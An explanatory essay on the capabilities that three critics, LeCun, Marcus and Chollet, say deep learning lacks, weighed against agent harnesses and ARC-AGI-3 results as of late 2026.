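# Memory, planning, world models, reasoning and skill acquisition: what critics said deep learning lacks, and where each stands in December 2026

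## What a deep learning system consists of, and how a missing part could be supplied

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, learns from examples. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators all use it. Three of its best-known critics are Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method who now works at New York University and the company AMI Labs; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series of tests. Between them, they believe deep learning systems lack five parts of intelligence: persistent memory, planning, world models, reasoning and the efficient acquisition of new skills. Developers answer that training can put these parts into a network, or that other software can add them around it. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what a system contains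 in 2026, because a claim about the network can seem to contradict a claim about the finished product even when both are true.

### The network and its training

A product such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a language model, a network that takes in text and produces text. The numbers inside the network are called its weights. Text enters as tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) writes this as p_θ(x_t | x_{t−L:t−1}), the probability of the next token x_t given the L tokens before it, where θ stands for the weights. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this step thousands of times for a long reply.

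Training sets the model's weights in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. LeCun's lecture slides *World Models* (2026) put the usual amount at 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the model gains knowledge of language and the world at this stage, along with some latent ability to reason, though next-token prediction does not model reasoning explicitly. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning with checked answers, in which a program checks the model's attempts at a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this kind of reinforcement learning the new major stage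 of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so a conversation with a user doesn't change them. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that a model on its own has no memory between calls. Apart from its weights, it can use only the text in its context window, the limited number of tokens it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls any one token less accurately as the window holds more of them. This happens partly because the network relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs.

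### An agent at work on a software fault

Suppose an online shop charges tax twice on orders with a discount code, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that feeds the model input, runs its tools, stores its notes and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which would handle the shop's bug roughly as follows.

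The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools (a shell for running commands, web search, a tool for keeping a list of planned steps), the current permissions, the name of the working folder and, last, the developer's request. The model's first output is some intermediate reasoning and a tool call, which is structured text naming a command, here a search of the shop's code for the word "tax". The model cannot run the command, so the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The next outputs might open a file, delete a duplicated line and start the shop's automatic tests. Two tests fail, the harness adds the error messages to the prompt, and the model makes another edit. When the model produces a message with no tool call, the loop ends and the developer reads that the fault is gone.

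Very little of this happens inside the network between calls. Codex resends the history with each call, and because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request, the history can outgrow the context window. Compaction replaces the history with a shorter record. In early versions of Codex, this record was a summary written by the model. The current version also keeps an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Claude Code, Anthropic's counterpart, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool results, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. An agent can also write notes to a file outside the window. If the developer returns next week with a bug in the refund code, the agent would have no record of the earlier work without that file, but a note of where the shop calculates tax may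 save it from having to search for that again.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study that runs medical tasks through interchangeable harnesses, formally defines a harness as three procedures: one builds the context, one executes the action and updates the state, and one determines when to stop. An agent is the pair (m, h) of model and harness, and any test score measures the pair. Harness code changes much faster than models do, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays unchanged.

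### The five disputed components

In plain terms:

- Persistent memory is the ability to keep what a system learned in one task and use it in a later one, after the original context has gone.
- Planning is working out a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and revising it when events turn out differently.
- A world model is a representation that predicts what state will follow from the present state and a given action.
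- Reasoning is drawing conclusions from available knowledge by steps that support them.
- Efficient skill acquisition is gaining much new skill from little prior knowledge and experience.

Of the five terms, "skill acquisition" causes the least confusion, and "world model" and "reasoning" cause the most. Chollet measures intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, and LeCun likewise defines it as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no prior training. Disagreements about memory and planning are mostly over how much a system needs. LeCun asks for factual, working, episodic and procedural memory, and for plans at several levels of detail, while others would settle for less.

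"World model" has no agreed meaning. LeCun means a causal predictor that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome in an abstract summary that leaves out most details. His slides expressly exclude simulators and video generators. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Marcus means a persistent, stable, updatable internal representation of some set of entities, such as a database of people and their addresses or a chess program's record of where each piece stands. He adds that he is not clear how LeCun defines the term. A system could have either kind of world model without the other. For the shop, Marcus's would be an accurate running record of each order with its discount and tax, while LeCun's would predict what an edit to the code will do to the totals before anyone runs it.

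Researchers outside this dispute also disagree about what a world model is. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), separates models built to understand the present situation from models built to predict the next one. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) identifies at least six kinds of research object that are called world models. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as LeCun's slides, notes that a video generator may be called a world model even if it cannot predict the effect of an action. The definition in the list uses the predictive sense. Whether a representation is also stable and updatable, as Marcus requires, is a separate question for each system.

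The meaning of "reasoning" varies even more, if anything. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) divides reasoning into formal reasoning by explicit rules, informal reasoning by intuition and experience, and embodied reasoning that depends on physical interaction. *Foundations of Large Language Models* treats it as a way of using more computation on harder problems, and by that standard the shop's agent reasons whenever it writes a longer intermediate text. LeCun says that agents built on language models map a state directly to an action with no reasoning at all, because he thinks reasoning requires a search through predicted consequences. Højer complains that the field defines reasoning as a logical process but applies the word to a format of written output.

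Højer also proposes a testable condition. If t rewords a problem x without changing its logic, the distance between p_θ(· | x) and p_θ(· | t(x)) should stay below some small ε. For example, an agent that follows the logic of the shop's code should still find the duplicated tax after every variable is renamed. This checks only consistency, and a system could be consistently wrong, but it is more informative about process than counting right answers.

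### Three places a component could come from

In Højer's formula, a model's output depends on the weights θ and the tokens in the window, apart from chance in picking each token. So there are three places to look for a missing part: the weights, which training produces; the tokens the model has already output; and the tokens that come from outside.

A component can be learned in the weights, as the shop agent's knowledge of programming languages is, and perhaps its habit of running the tests before reporting success. It can be computed during use, in a long chain of intermediate reasoning or in notes that sit in the context. Or outside software can provide it: the shell, the test suite, a search program, a store of files that survives from one week to the next. (Some research systems change their weights during use. That counts here as learning in the weights.)

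These categories overlap, and notes are hard to classify. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes giving Claude simple ways to choose what to keep, whereas the common approach is to build retrieval software around the model. Claude's choice draws on its weights, the text of the notes is computed during use, and the harness stores it. Notes count here as computed during use while they stay in the context, and as outside software once the harness has to save and retrieve them.

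Components can also move from outside software into the model, so a statement that outside software supplies a component applies only to a particular system at a particular date. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning began as a wrapper that outside researchers built around the model GPT-3, then became an internal project at OpenAI, and reached customers inside the model o1. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, expects the best general ideas from harness research to follow the same path.

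### A yardstick

The yardstick for every component is this reference's own, and none of the critics proposed it. A component counts as supplied when:

1. the system passes a test that the critics set or would accept;
2. the material of the test was not in its training;
3. removing the claimed source makes performance fall.

The second condition is hard for outsiders to verify because companies keep their training data private, but a model's output sometimes contains clues. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles written as grids of integers, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, yet the model's reasoning matched the integers to the correct ARC-AGI colours. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that such puzzles were well represented in training. Keeping test items private gives only limited protection, because a developer can generate and train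 on millions of close imitations, which have to count as the same material.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the third condition. A company gives its coding agent a notes file, and the agent goes from fixing 45 of 100 unfamiliar faults to fixing 70. The company announces that its agent now has memory, but the same update also added a better tool for searching code. When testers remove the notes and keep the search tool, the agent fixes 68. The notes therefore account for at most two of the additional fixes, which could easily be luck, and the search tool accounts for nearly all of the improvement. If the score had dropped to 47, the company would have had good evidence for its claim. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, warns against confusing better memory with better access to tools.

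Results from removing part of a real system can be hard to interpret. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported tests of one model in two harnesses on unfamiliar games. With a basic harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, turning the reasoning setting down from maximum to none cut the score from 62.7% to 35.2%. With a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction, the same change cut the score only from 98.6% to 96.7%. A part's contribution depends on what else can take its place, so a small fall does not prove that the part does nothing. A large fall can also mislead if developers trained the model to work with the part that the testers removed.

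### Why one score cannot settle a component

People can build their own intelligence into a harness. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to write harnesses for three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of theirs. On another game it scored 0.0% either way. The 97.1% is a real result, but much of the credit belongs to the people who worked out the strategy. Testing a model in several harnesses shows some of the harness's effect on the score, so *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, runs each of nine models in five harnesses.

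Astra's best score, 99.9%, cost $18,817. That is about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set at launch, compared with roughly $13 in fees for each game a human volunteer attempted. Every published Astra run on this set exceeded the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's testing policy. The score measures efficiency in moves and leaves out the computation between them, so a system can score well while using a lot of computation. The cost matters little to whether the system can plan, but it matters a good deal to whether it learns as cheaply as a person.

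Any single test is also narrow. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but declines to call the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that the real world often lacks. Fixing the shop's fault also has a definite goal, since the tests either pass or fail. No test suite could have marked the answer if the developer had asked whether the shop should offer discounts at all.

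## What LeCun, Marcus and Chollet say is missing

Each of the three critics has a favourite example of failure. LeCun cites a robot that cannot clear a dinner table. Marcus cites a small neural network that learned to copy even numbers but then could not copy an odd one. Chollet cites a program that plays one game superbly but needs its developers' help with the next. They propose different remedies, so a new result can satisfy one of them but not another.

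### LeCun: predicting and planning in the physical world

In *World Models*, his slides of April 2026, LeCun points out that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher without training for it, and that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He asks why systems that write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad cannot do the same, and answers that language is simple and the physical world is messy.

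LeCun says language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He also wants systems to do new tasks without prior training, but he expects that to follow from planning, since a system that can search through predicted consequences may solve a problem it hasn't seen before.

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) set out the design that LeCun still uses. He wanted machines that learn about the world largely by watching it, plan at several levels of detail, and reason in ways compatible with gradient-based learning, which trains a neural network by adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Meta AI, where he then worked, published an outline of the design's six modules. In a robot carrying a full cup of coffee to a table, the perception module would estimate the present state of the room from the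 robot's sensors. The world model predicts the result of a possible movement, the cost module scores how bad each predicted state would be, and the actor searches for the sequence of movements with the lowest total cost. A short-term memory holds the states and costs, and the configurator sets up the other modules for the task. Every module is differentiable, so it can compute how a small change in its input would change its output. The system can therefore trace the high predicted cost of spilling the coffee back through the world model to the movement that would cause it, and adjust that movement before making it.

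LeCun's example of planning at several levels is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. At the top level, he considers the distance to Paris and decides that he must get to an airport. That becomes the goal of the level below, where he chooses between a taxi and a train. At a lower level still, he plans how to get down to the street. Nobody can predict the traffic in detail hours ahead, so the higher levels leave it out. For the same reason, he wants the world model to be a JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of the next state rather than every detail.

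This design explains LeCun's complaint that agents built on language models have no way to imagine the effects of their actions. But a coding agent that writes "this edit will probably break the refund tests" before making the edit has predicted a consequence, if only in words. To support his complaint, LeCun would have to show that such predictions are too unreliable to plan with, or that the agent doesn't search through them. In the slides he asserts the complaint without showing either.

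LeCun argues for training on video and other sensor data by calculating that a four-year-old has received slightly more data through the eyes than a language model gets in training. A language model is typically trained on 30 trillion tokens of text, which at 3 bytes each come to about 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte per second, which makes about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes.

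The figures are reasonable, but it is unclear what they prove. One moment of sight is nearly identical to the next, whereas text is a summary of what somebody thought worth writing down, so a byte of one is hardly equal to a byte of the other. The repetition may well help a learner by making the next moment predictable, but then what matters is the predictability, not the number of bytes. Blind children are a harder problem for the argument. Marcus (2020) notes in a footnote to *The Next Decade in AI* that they develop rich internal models of the world and learn a good deal of language without any visual input. They do have touch, hearing and a body that acts on things, so LeCun could still make the weaker claim that some sensory experience is necessary, but he could not base it on the capacity of the optic nerve.

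LeCun's best-known argument concerns errors that accumulate. In talks in 2023 he argued that a model that produces one token after another will drift away from acceptable answers exponentially fast. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and that one wrong step ruins the result. The probability of getting through n steps is then

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of success over 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the argument holds, a system that looks dependable on short tasks will almost always fail on long ones.

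The usual reply is that the formula leaves out error correction. If the system catches and corrects a share r of its errors, the effective error rate is e(1 − r). With r at 99%, the rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of success over 1,000 steps rises to 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. For example, an agent can correct errors in its code by running tests and editing the code again when some fail.

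Repair only postpones the decline, though. At 10,000 steps, the same agent's success rate is back to 37%. The rate is also very sensitive to r, since an agent that catches 90% of its errors instead of 99% succeeds at 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. So the argument no longer shows that long tasks are impossible, but only measurement can show what share of their own errors agents catch and whether that share holds up as tasks get longer. The share should be high where a program can check the work. But if an agent misread the tax rules on the first day and wrote its tests to match, its tests would not catch the mistake. LeCun does not use the argument in his April 2026 slides and relies on the missing world model instead.

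LeCun has not softened his other views. He called the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In his slides, he advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. He also advises replacing reinforcement learning with planning that uses a world model, and keeping reinforcement learning only to correct the system when a plan turns out differently from the prediction. He thinks that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to pursue the alternative, so he has a commercial interest in being right, as his opponents do in his being wrong.

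The lecture came five months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In a September test, ARC Prize let Astra run code while it played an unfamiliar maze game. Astra wrote one program to model the moving patrols and another to compare its predictions with what happened. It was predicting the effects of actions and planning with those predictions, which LeCun had said agents built on language models could not do. However, the maze had fixed rules and a small grid, so the result doesn't test his claim about noisy, continuous data from the physical world.

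### Marcus: symbols, knowledge and records of particular things

In 1997 Marcus trained some small neural networks to return whatever binary number they were given, which is the rule f(x) = x. He trained them only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The networks learned to copy these and could usually copy new even numbers too. But when he gave them 15, which is 1111, they returned 1110, which is 14.

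During training, the output unit for the last digit only ever had to produce 0, so it learned to produce 0. What the network had learned about copying the other digits did not carry over to that one. A person who sees four examples notices that the output is always the same as the input and applies the rule to any number. Marcus found that adding units and layers made no difference.

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, argued that much larger systems had the same weakness. He listed ten concerns, including the need for enormous amounts of data, poor transfer from one task to another, trouble with cause and effect, and difficulty combining what a network learns with what people already know. He thought many of these arose because a network does well on cases that lie among its training examples but starts to fail on cases further out. He had good evidence at the time. When Robin Jia and Percy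 Liang added an irrelevant sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when other researchers changed the height of the paddle.

Ordinary software doesn't fail in this way. A program that contains y = x + 2 gives the right answer for numbers nobody has tried, because the operation applies to the variable x and not to remembered cases. Marcus calls this symbol manipulation and gives it four ingredients: variables, the values they can take, bindings that connect the two, and operations over variables. He thinks people have something similar. If someone defines a "schmister" as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, listeners can say at once whether they have one. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1999, seven-month-old infants picked up the pattern in "la ta ta"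 and recognised it in syllables they had not heard before.

Symbols don't learn by themselves, however, so in 2020 Marcus proposed a hybrid. Robust intelligence would require four things:

- an architecture that joins learning from large data sets to symbol manipulation;
- a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, built up from initial frameworks for space, time and causality;
- ways of reasoning with that knowledge;
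- cognitive models, his term for updatable records of particular people and things, their properties and what has happened to them.

To show why the last of these matters, Marcus told GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that he had dropped his clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, then asked where they were. It answered "at my mom's house". GPT-2 had correctly predicted that a place should come next, but it had no record of where these clothes were. By contrast, Cyc, a decades-old project to write common sense down in logic, could draw subtle inferences about who believed what in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the story into logic by hand. Marcus said that a system able to read a plot summary and build a model of the story unaided would be a major step forward, a fair test that no system could pass at the time.

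Marcus's examples are out of date, and GPT-2's trouble with laundry is not evidence about a 2026 model. Nor does the copying experiment prove something about all neural networks. Marcus notes that the outcome depends on how the designer represents the problem, and that convolution, a common design, solves one class of such problems because the solution is built into the network's structure. There remains a suspicion that a larger training set extends the range of what a system can handle without removing the limit. This is hard to refute, because a critic can always test cases further outside that range.

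#### Do coding agents prove him right?

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus says the leaked source code of Claude Code proves him right. He points to a 3,167-line piece of code at the centre of the program, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, which he describes as largely one big IF-THEN conditional out of classical AI. He says Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He says the same of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and of any model that calls a code interpreter, since a symbolic system then does an important part of the work.

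Marcus already held this position in 2020, when he called AlphaGo and Google Search hybrids and predicted that people would soon wonder why deep learning had tried to do without symbols. The objection is that Claude Code supports a much weaker thesis than the one he is famous for.

Marcus wrote in 2020 that every web browser, operating system and app runs on symbol manipulation, as does the software that trains neural networks. By that standard almost any harness is symbolic, so the label "neurosymbolic" cannot distinguish a good agent from a bad one. A sympathetic reader commented under the post that the checks for unacceptable output around GPT-3 already used simple string matching, which means symbolic parts were present even when the systems were poor.

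In 2020 Marcus saw no obvious way to connect a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to more sophisticated systems for reasoning. He wrote that its lack of cognitive models was bleak news for anyone hoping to use it as input to a reasoning system. In Claude Code, a transformer reads an untidy request, decides which commands to run and writes the programs that the symbolic tools carry out. The success of this arrangement is evidence for hybrids, but also against his view that the neural network would be too unreliable to provide the input to the symbolic part.

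The word "because" is the weakest part of the claim. The length of a file shows that the code exists, but not how much it contributes. Measuring that would require running the same harness with an older model, and the same model with a minimal harness. The nearest comparison comes from games, not programming. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the same harness, OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Astra scored 62.7%. A different harness then raised Astra's score to 99.9%. The model and the harness both mattered, but the larger gain came with the new model.

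Marcus was right that useful systems would combine the two kinds of computation. Claude Code gives little support to the stronger claim that symbols must be part of the machinery that does the thinking, because its symbolic tools sit outside the network, which controls when they run. Marcus also claims less than the word "vindication" suggests, since by his own count only the first of his four steps has happened.

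Marcus's reaction to Astra raises the same question. While playing unfamiliar games, Astra wrote itself notes in shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which ARC Prize explains as a turn counter with the player's location, what it is carrying and the direction it faces. This is very close to what Marcus meant by a cognitive model. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models. Yet in 2020 he had written that waiting for cognitive models to emerge from larger and larger training sets "is like waiting for a miracle". He was right about what a capable system would need, whether OpenAI built in a dedicated symbolic component or Astra learned to write these notes in training, but in the second case he was wrong about how a system could get there. OpenAI has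 not explained how Astra works in enough detail to tell which happened, as Marcus complains in the same post.

Marcus calls the post very tentative. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects Astra to do best where a program can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He would like to see it try the ten tasks from the bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. As of September 3, he knew of no system that had succeeded at any of them.

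### Chollet: how cheaply a system gains a skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that playing chess well does not show that a machine is intelligent. People have to learn chess, so a person who plays it well is probably good at learning other things too. But a developer can write knowledge of chess into a program or let it practise on unlimited games, raising its skill as far as resources allow. The program's skill then reflects the intelligence of its developers. Therefore, no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a wide range of new tasks.

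So he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks, over some stated range of tasks, allowing for how far those tasks depart from the training examples. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

The average gives more weight to tasks that people value more. The other terms have exact definitions based on the length of computer programs. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough, and H(S | K) the length of what remains to be written when K is already available. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start, 1 − H(S | starting system) ÷ H(S). Generalisation difficulty is the share still unwritten given both the starting system and the shortest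 program that performs perfectly on the training examples. Experience is the sum of the relevant new information the system receives at each training step, divided by H(S).

Chollet gives a small example of why fitting the training examples is not enough. Suppose a system learns that the answer is "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. The shortest rule that fits is "true above zero", but it fails if the next case is −0.1 and the correct answer is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the answer from the nearest one succeeds. Preparing for new cases therefore requires keeping more information than the simplest rule that fits past ones.

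To see how the whole formula works, imagine two systems that learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard. A needs a few games and B needs many more. B's developer then trains it in advance on a million close imitations of the game. The numbers here are invented:

| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
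| B | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| B after the imitations | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

A's intelligence score is twice B's, although they play the game equally well. After seeing the imitations, B plays best of all but has by far the lowest intelligence score, because it already has most of the solution before it starts and the game hardly differs from what it has seen. This is why Chollet doesn't count memorised skill as intelligence. Such skill may be extremely useful, but it doesn't show how the system would handle the next game.

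Chollet's definition counts only information relevant to the task, so it doesn't imply that language models must be unintelligent because they have read so much, as people sometimes think. He says explicitly that it barely penalises a large system for irrelevant knowledge. A model that has read every cookery book and then learns a strange card game in five minutes would do well. It is hard to decide which information was relevant, and outsiders can rarely do so for a model with private training data.

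Nobody can calculate the terms in Chollet's formula exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide and recommends a practical substitute, which is to give people and machines the same unfamiliar tasks, assume only the knowledge that people are born with, and compare how much practice each needs. ARC-AGI is based on this idea. He admitted in 2019 that nobody had yet shown that success on the test predicts success at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) develops this concern, arguing that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class.

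Chollet's remedy follows from a distinction between intelligence and its product. A program that plays a game is the product, and the intelligence belongs to whatever wrote it. He therefore proposes building a system that writes programs, and he sketched one for the original puzzles. It would start with a small programming language whose basic operations embody the knowledge people are born with about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. It would use this language to generate many candidate programs that turn the example inputs into the example outputs, and rank them by simplicity or likelihood, using a measure learned from earlier puzzles. It would then run the best three on the new input. Because such a system composes a solution for each task, it doesn't need to have seen the task before.

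Chollet later gave deep learning a larger role. The Decoder reports that he wants to use it for quick pattern recognition, alongside symbolic reasoning for structured problems, and that he saw a real shift in 2024 towards "test-time adaptation", in which a system modifies itself while it works on a new problem. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still held that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". So by 2025 he was criticizing models that stay fixed and recall what they learned, and no longer deep learning as a whole.

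After the release of ARC-AGI-3, he further objected that models did well only inside elaborate scaffolding that people had built for them, and that the scaffolding was the human intelligence, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. This was a good description of a harness with a strategy for a particular game written into it. It fits Astra less well, because the harness behind its 99.9% score preserves the model's own reasoning rather than a person's advice about how to play.

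Astra did change his mind about the pace. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet called progress "twice as fast" as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He had good reason to. ARC Prize had expected that machines would go on needing many more moves than people even after they could finish the games, and Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. (In October Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprinted Chollet's remark that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. The remark dates from 2024 and is not a comment on Astra.)

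Shortening a forecast for AGI is different from saying it has arrived, as Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has done. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also said of AGI, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither of them named a definition or a test. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met the efficiency requirement, measured in moves, on one kind of game. Acquiring any skill a human can is a much larger demand, and ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and systems that improve themselves.

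### Where they disagree with one another

LeCun, Marcus and Chollet differ enough that they would judge success differently. LeCun and Chollet define intelligence in nearly the same way, and both regard human intelligence as specialised. Marcus cares more about reliability. A system that learned a new game in minutes and still made absurd mistakes one time in fifty might satisfy Chollet, but it would certainly not satisfy Marcus.

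The three critics line up differently on how to build such a system. Marcus and Chollet both want to join symbolic programs to neural networks and to build in some basic knowledge of objects, space and number or causality from the start. LeCun wants the system to learn about the world largely by observation, and wants reasoning to stay differentiable throughout. This difference matters when assessing Astra's notes. Marcus considers them the right kind of world model, and Chollet sees the play they supported as a reason to expect AGI sooner. They do not meet LeCun's demand for a predictor that learns from continuous, noisy data.

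Only Chollet has turned his demand into a standing benchmark. The tests below for LeCun and Marcus come from challenges they named in the works above, and neither has set a pass mark for them.

| Critic | Missing component | Proposed remedy | Test he would accept | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | World model | A predictor of abstract states, trained on video and other sensor data | A robot that clears a table without training for it; a car that learns to drive in about 20 hours | Marcus: wider sensory input would not by itself supply records of particular things |
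| LeCun | Planning and reasoning | A search through predicted consequences, at several levels of detail | Solving a new problem by search at the first meeting | Marcus and Chollet want explicit symbols or programs; LeCun wants every module differentiable |
| LeCun | Persistent memory | Factual, working, episodic and procedural memory within one architecture | None specified | Marcus puts the weight on updatable records of individuals |
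| Marcus | Reasoning | Operations over variables, joined to neural networks and a large store of knowledge | Correct answers well outside the training examples, and in open-ended real tasks | LeCun: reasoning should be compatible with gradient-based learning |
| Marcus | World model, as a cognitive model | Updatable records, with frameworks for space, time and causality built in | Building a detailed model of a story from a plot summary, unaided | LeCun: the system should learn about the world largely by observation |
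| Chollet | Efficient skill acquisition | A search for programs, guided by deep learning and basic innate knowledge | Learning any skill a person can, with no more practice than a person needs | Marcus: success on ARC-AGI is no proof of general intelligence |

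## The case that the missing parts can be trained in or added

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, traces the developers' case to Alan Turing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls reading Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Turing thought nobody could write down all the rules for answering questions, and suggested building a "child machine" that a teacher would train with rewards and punishments. A machine that learns might find a solution that nobody understands well enough to program. When Brockman asked about AI research at Harvard, his professors showed him hand-coded grammar parsers, and he decided the approach would never scale.

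### What developers say supplies each part

In this view, general learning produces abilities that nobody designed, post-training draws them out and extends them, and simple software handles storage and exact computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, plus "targeted training for professional environments". For long jobs, Codex now lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search its earlier windows for anything the notes left out. Anthropic similarly advises harness designers to give Claude simple ways to choose what to keep.

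Asked whether AGI would require a model that keeps learning by updating its weights, Brockman said that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail. He cares whether the system learns from its user and adapts. He also said that two years earlier people would have insisted on very long contexts, but a scratchpad with shorter contexts had gone "unreasonably far". So developers have also been wrong about which part would supply an ability, even when they correctly expected that some part would.

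Judging a system only by its behaviour makes it easier to say that AGI has arrived. "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," Brockman said of Astra, as quoted by Gizmodo from Wired. According to Fortune (2026), he links the start of that era to computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen as a person would. He left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

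OpenAI's figures from November are more modest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without help finish 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

The idea that abilities emerge without anyone designing them in is somewhat at odds with "targeted training". If Astra's progress came mainly from better general learning, it should show up on nearly every test. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, up from 22.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1%. But the gains over Sol were small on the programming test DeepSWE (72.7% to 74.1%) and on LifeSciBench (59.9% to 60.3%). Tests differ in how much they respond to any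 improvement, so these uneven gains are weak evidence on their own. They do fit the argument in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models succeed where they have enough knowledge of a field and their answers can be checked exactly, and that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way.

A developer can reply that training on more fields would fix this. That may well work, but then the claim is only that a model can learn whatever people can set up training for, which is narrower than the claim Brockman took from Turing.

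### The argument from limits that fell

One argument is that deep learning systems have already done things critics said they could not, so they will probably overcome the limits critics name today. Many people find this persuasive, and the speed of recent progress gives them reason to. But the argument depends on the critics' earlier predictions having been clear enough to be proved wrong.

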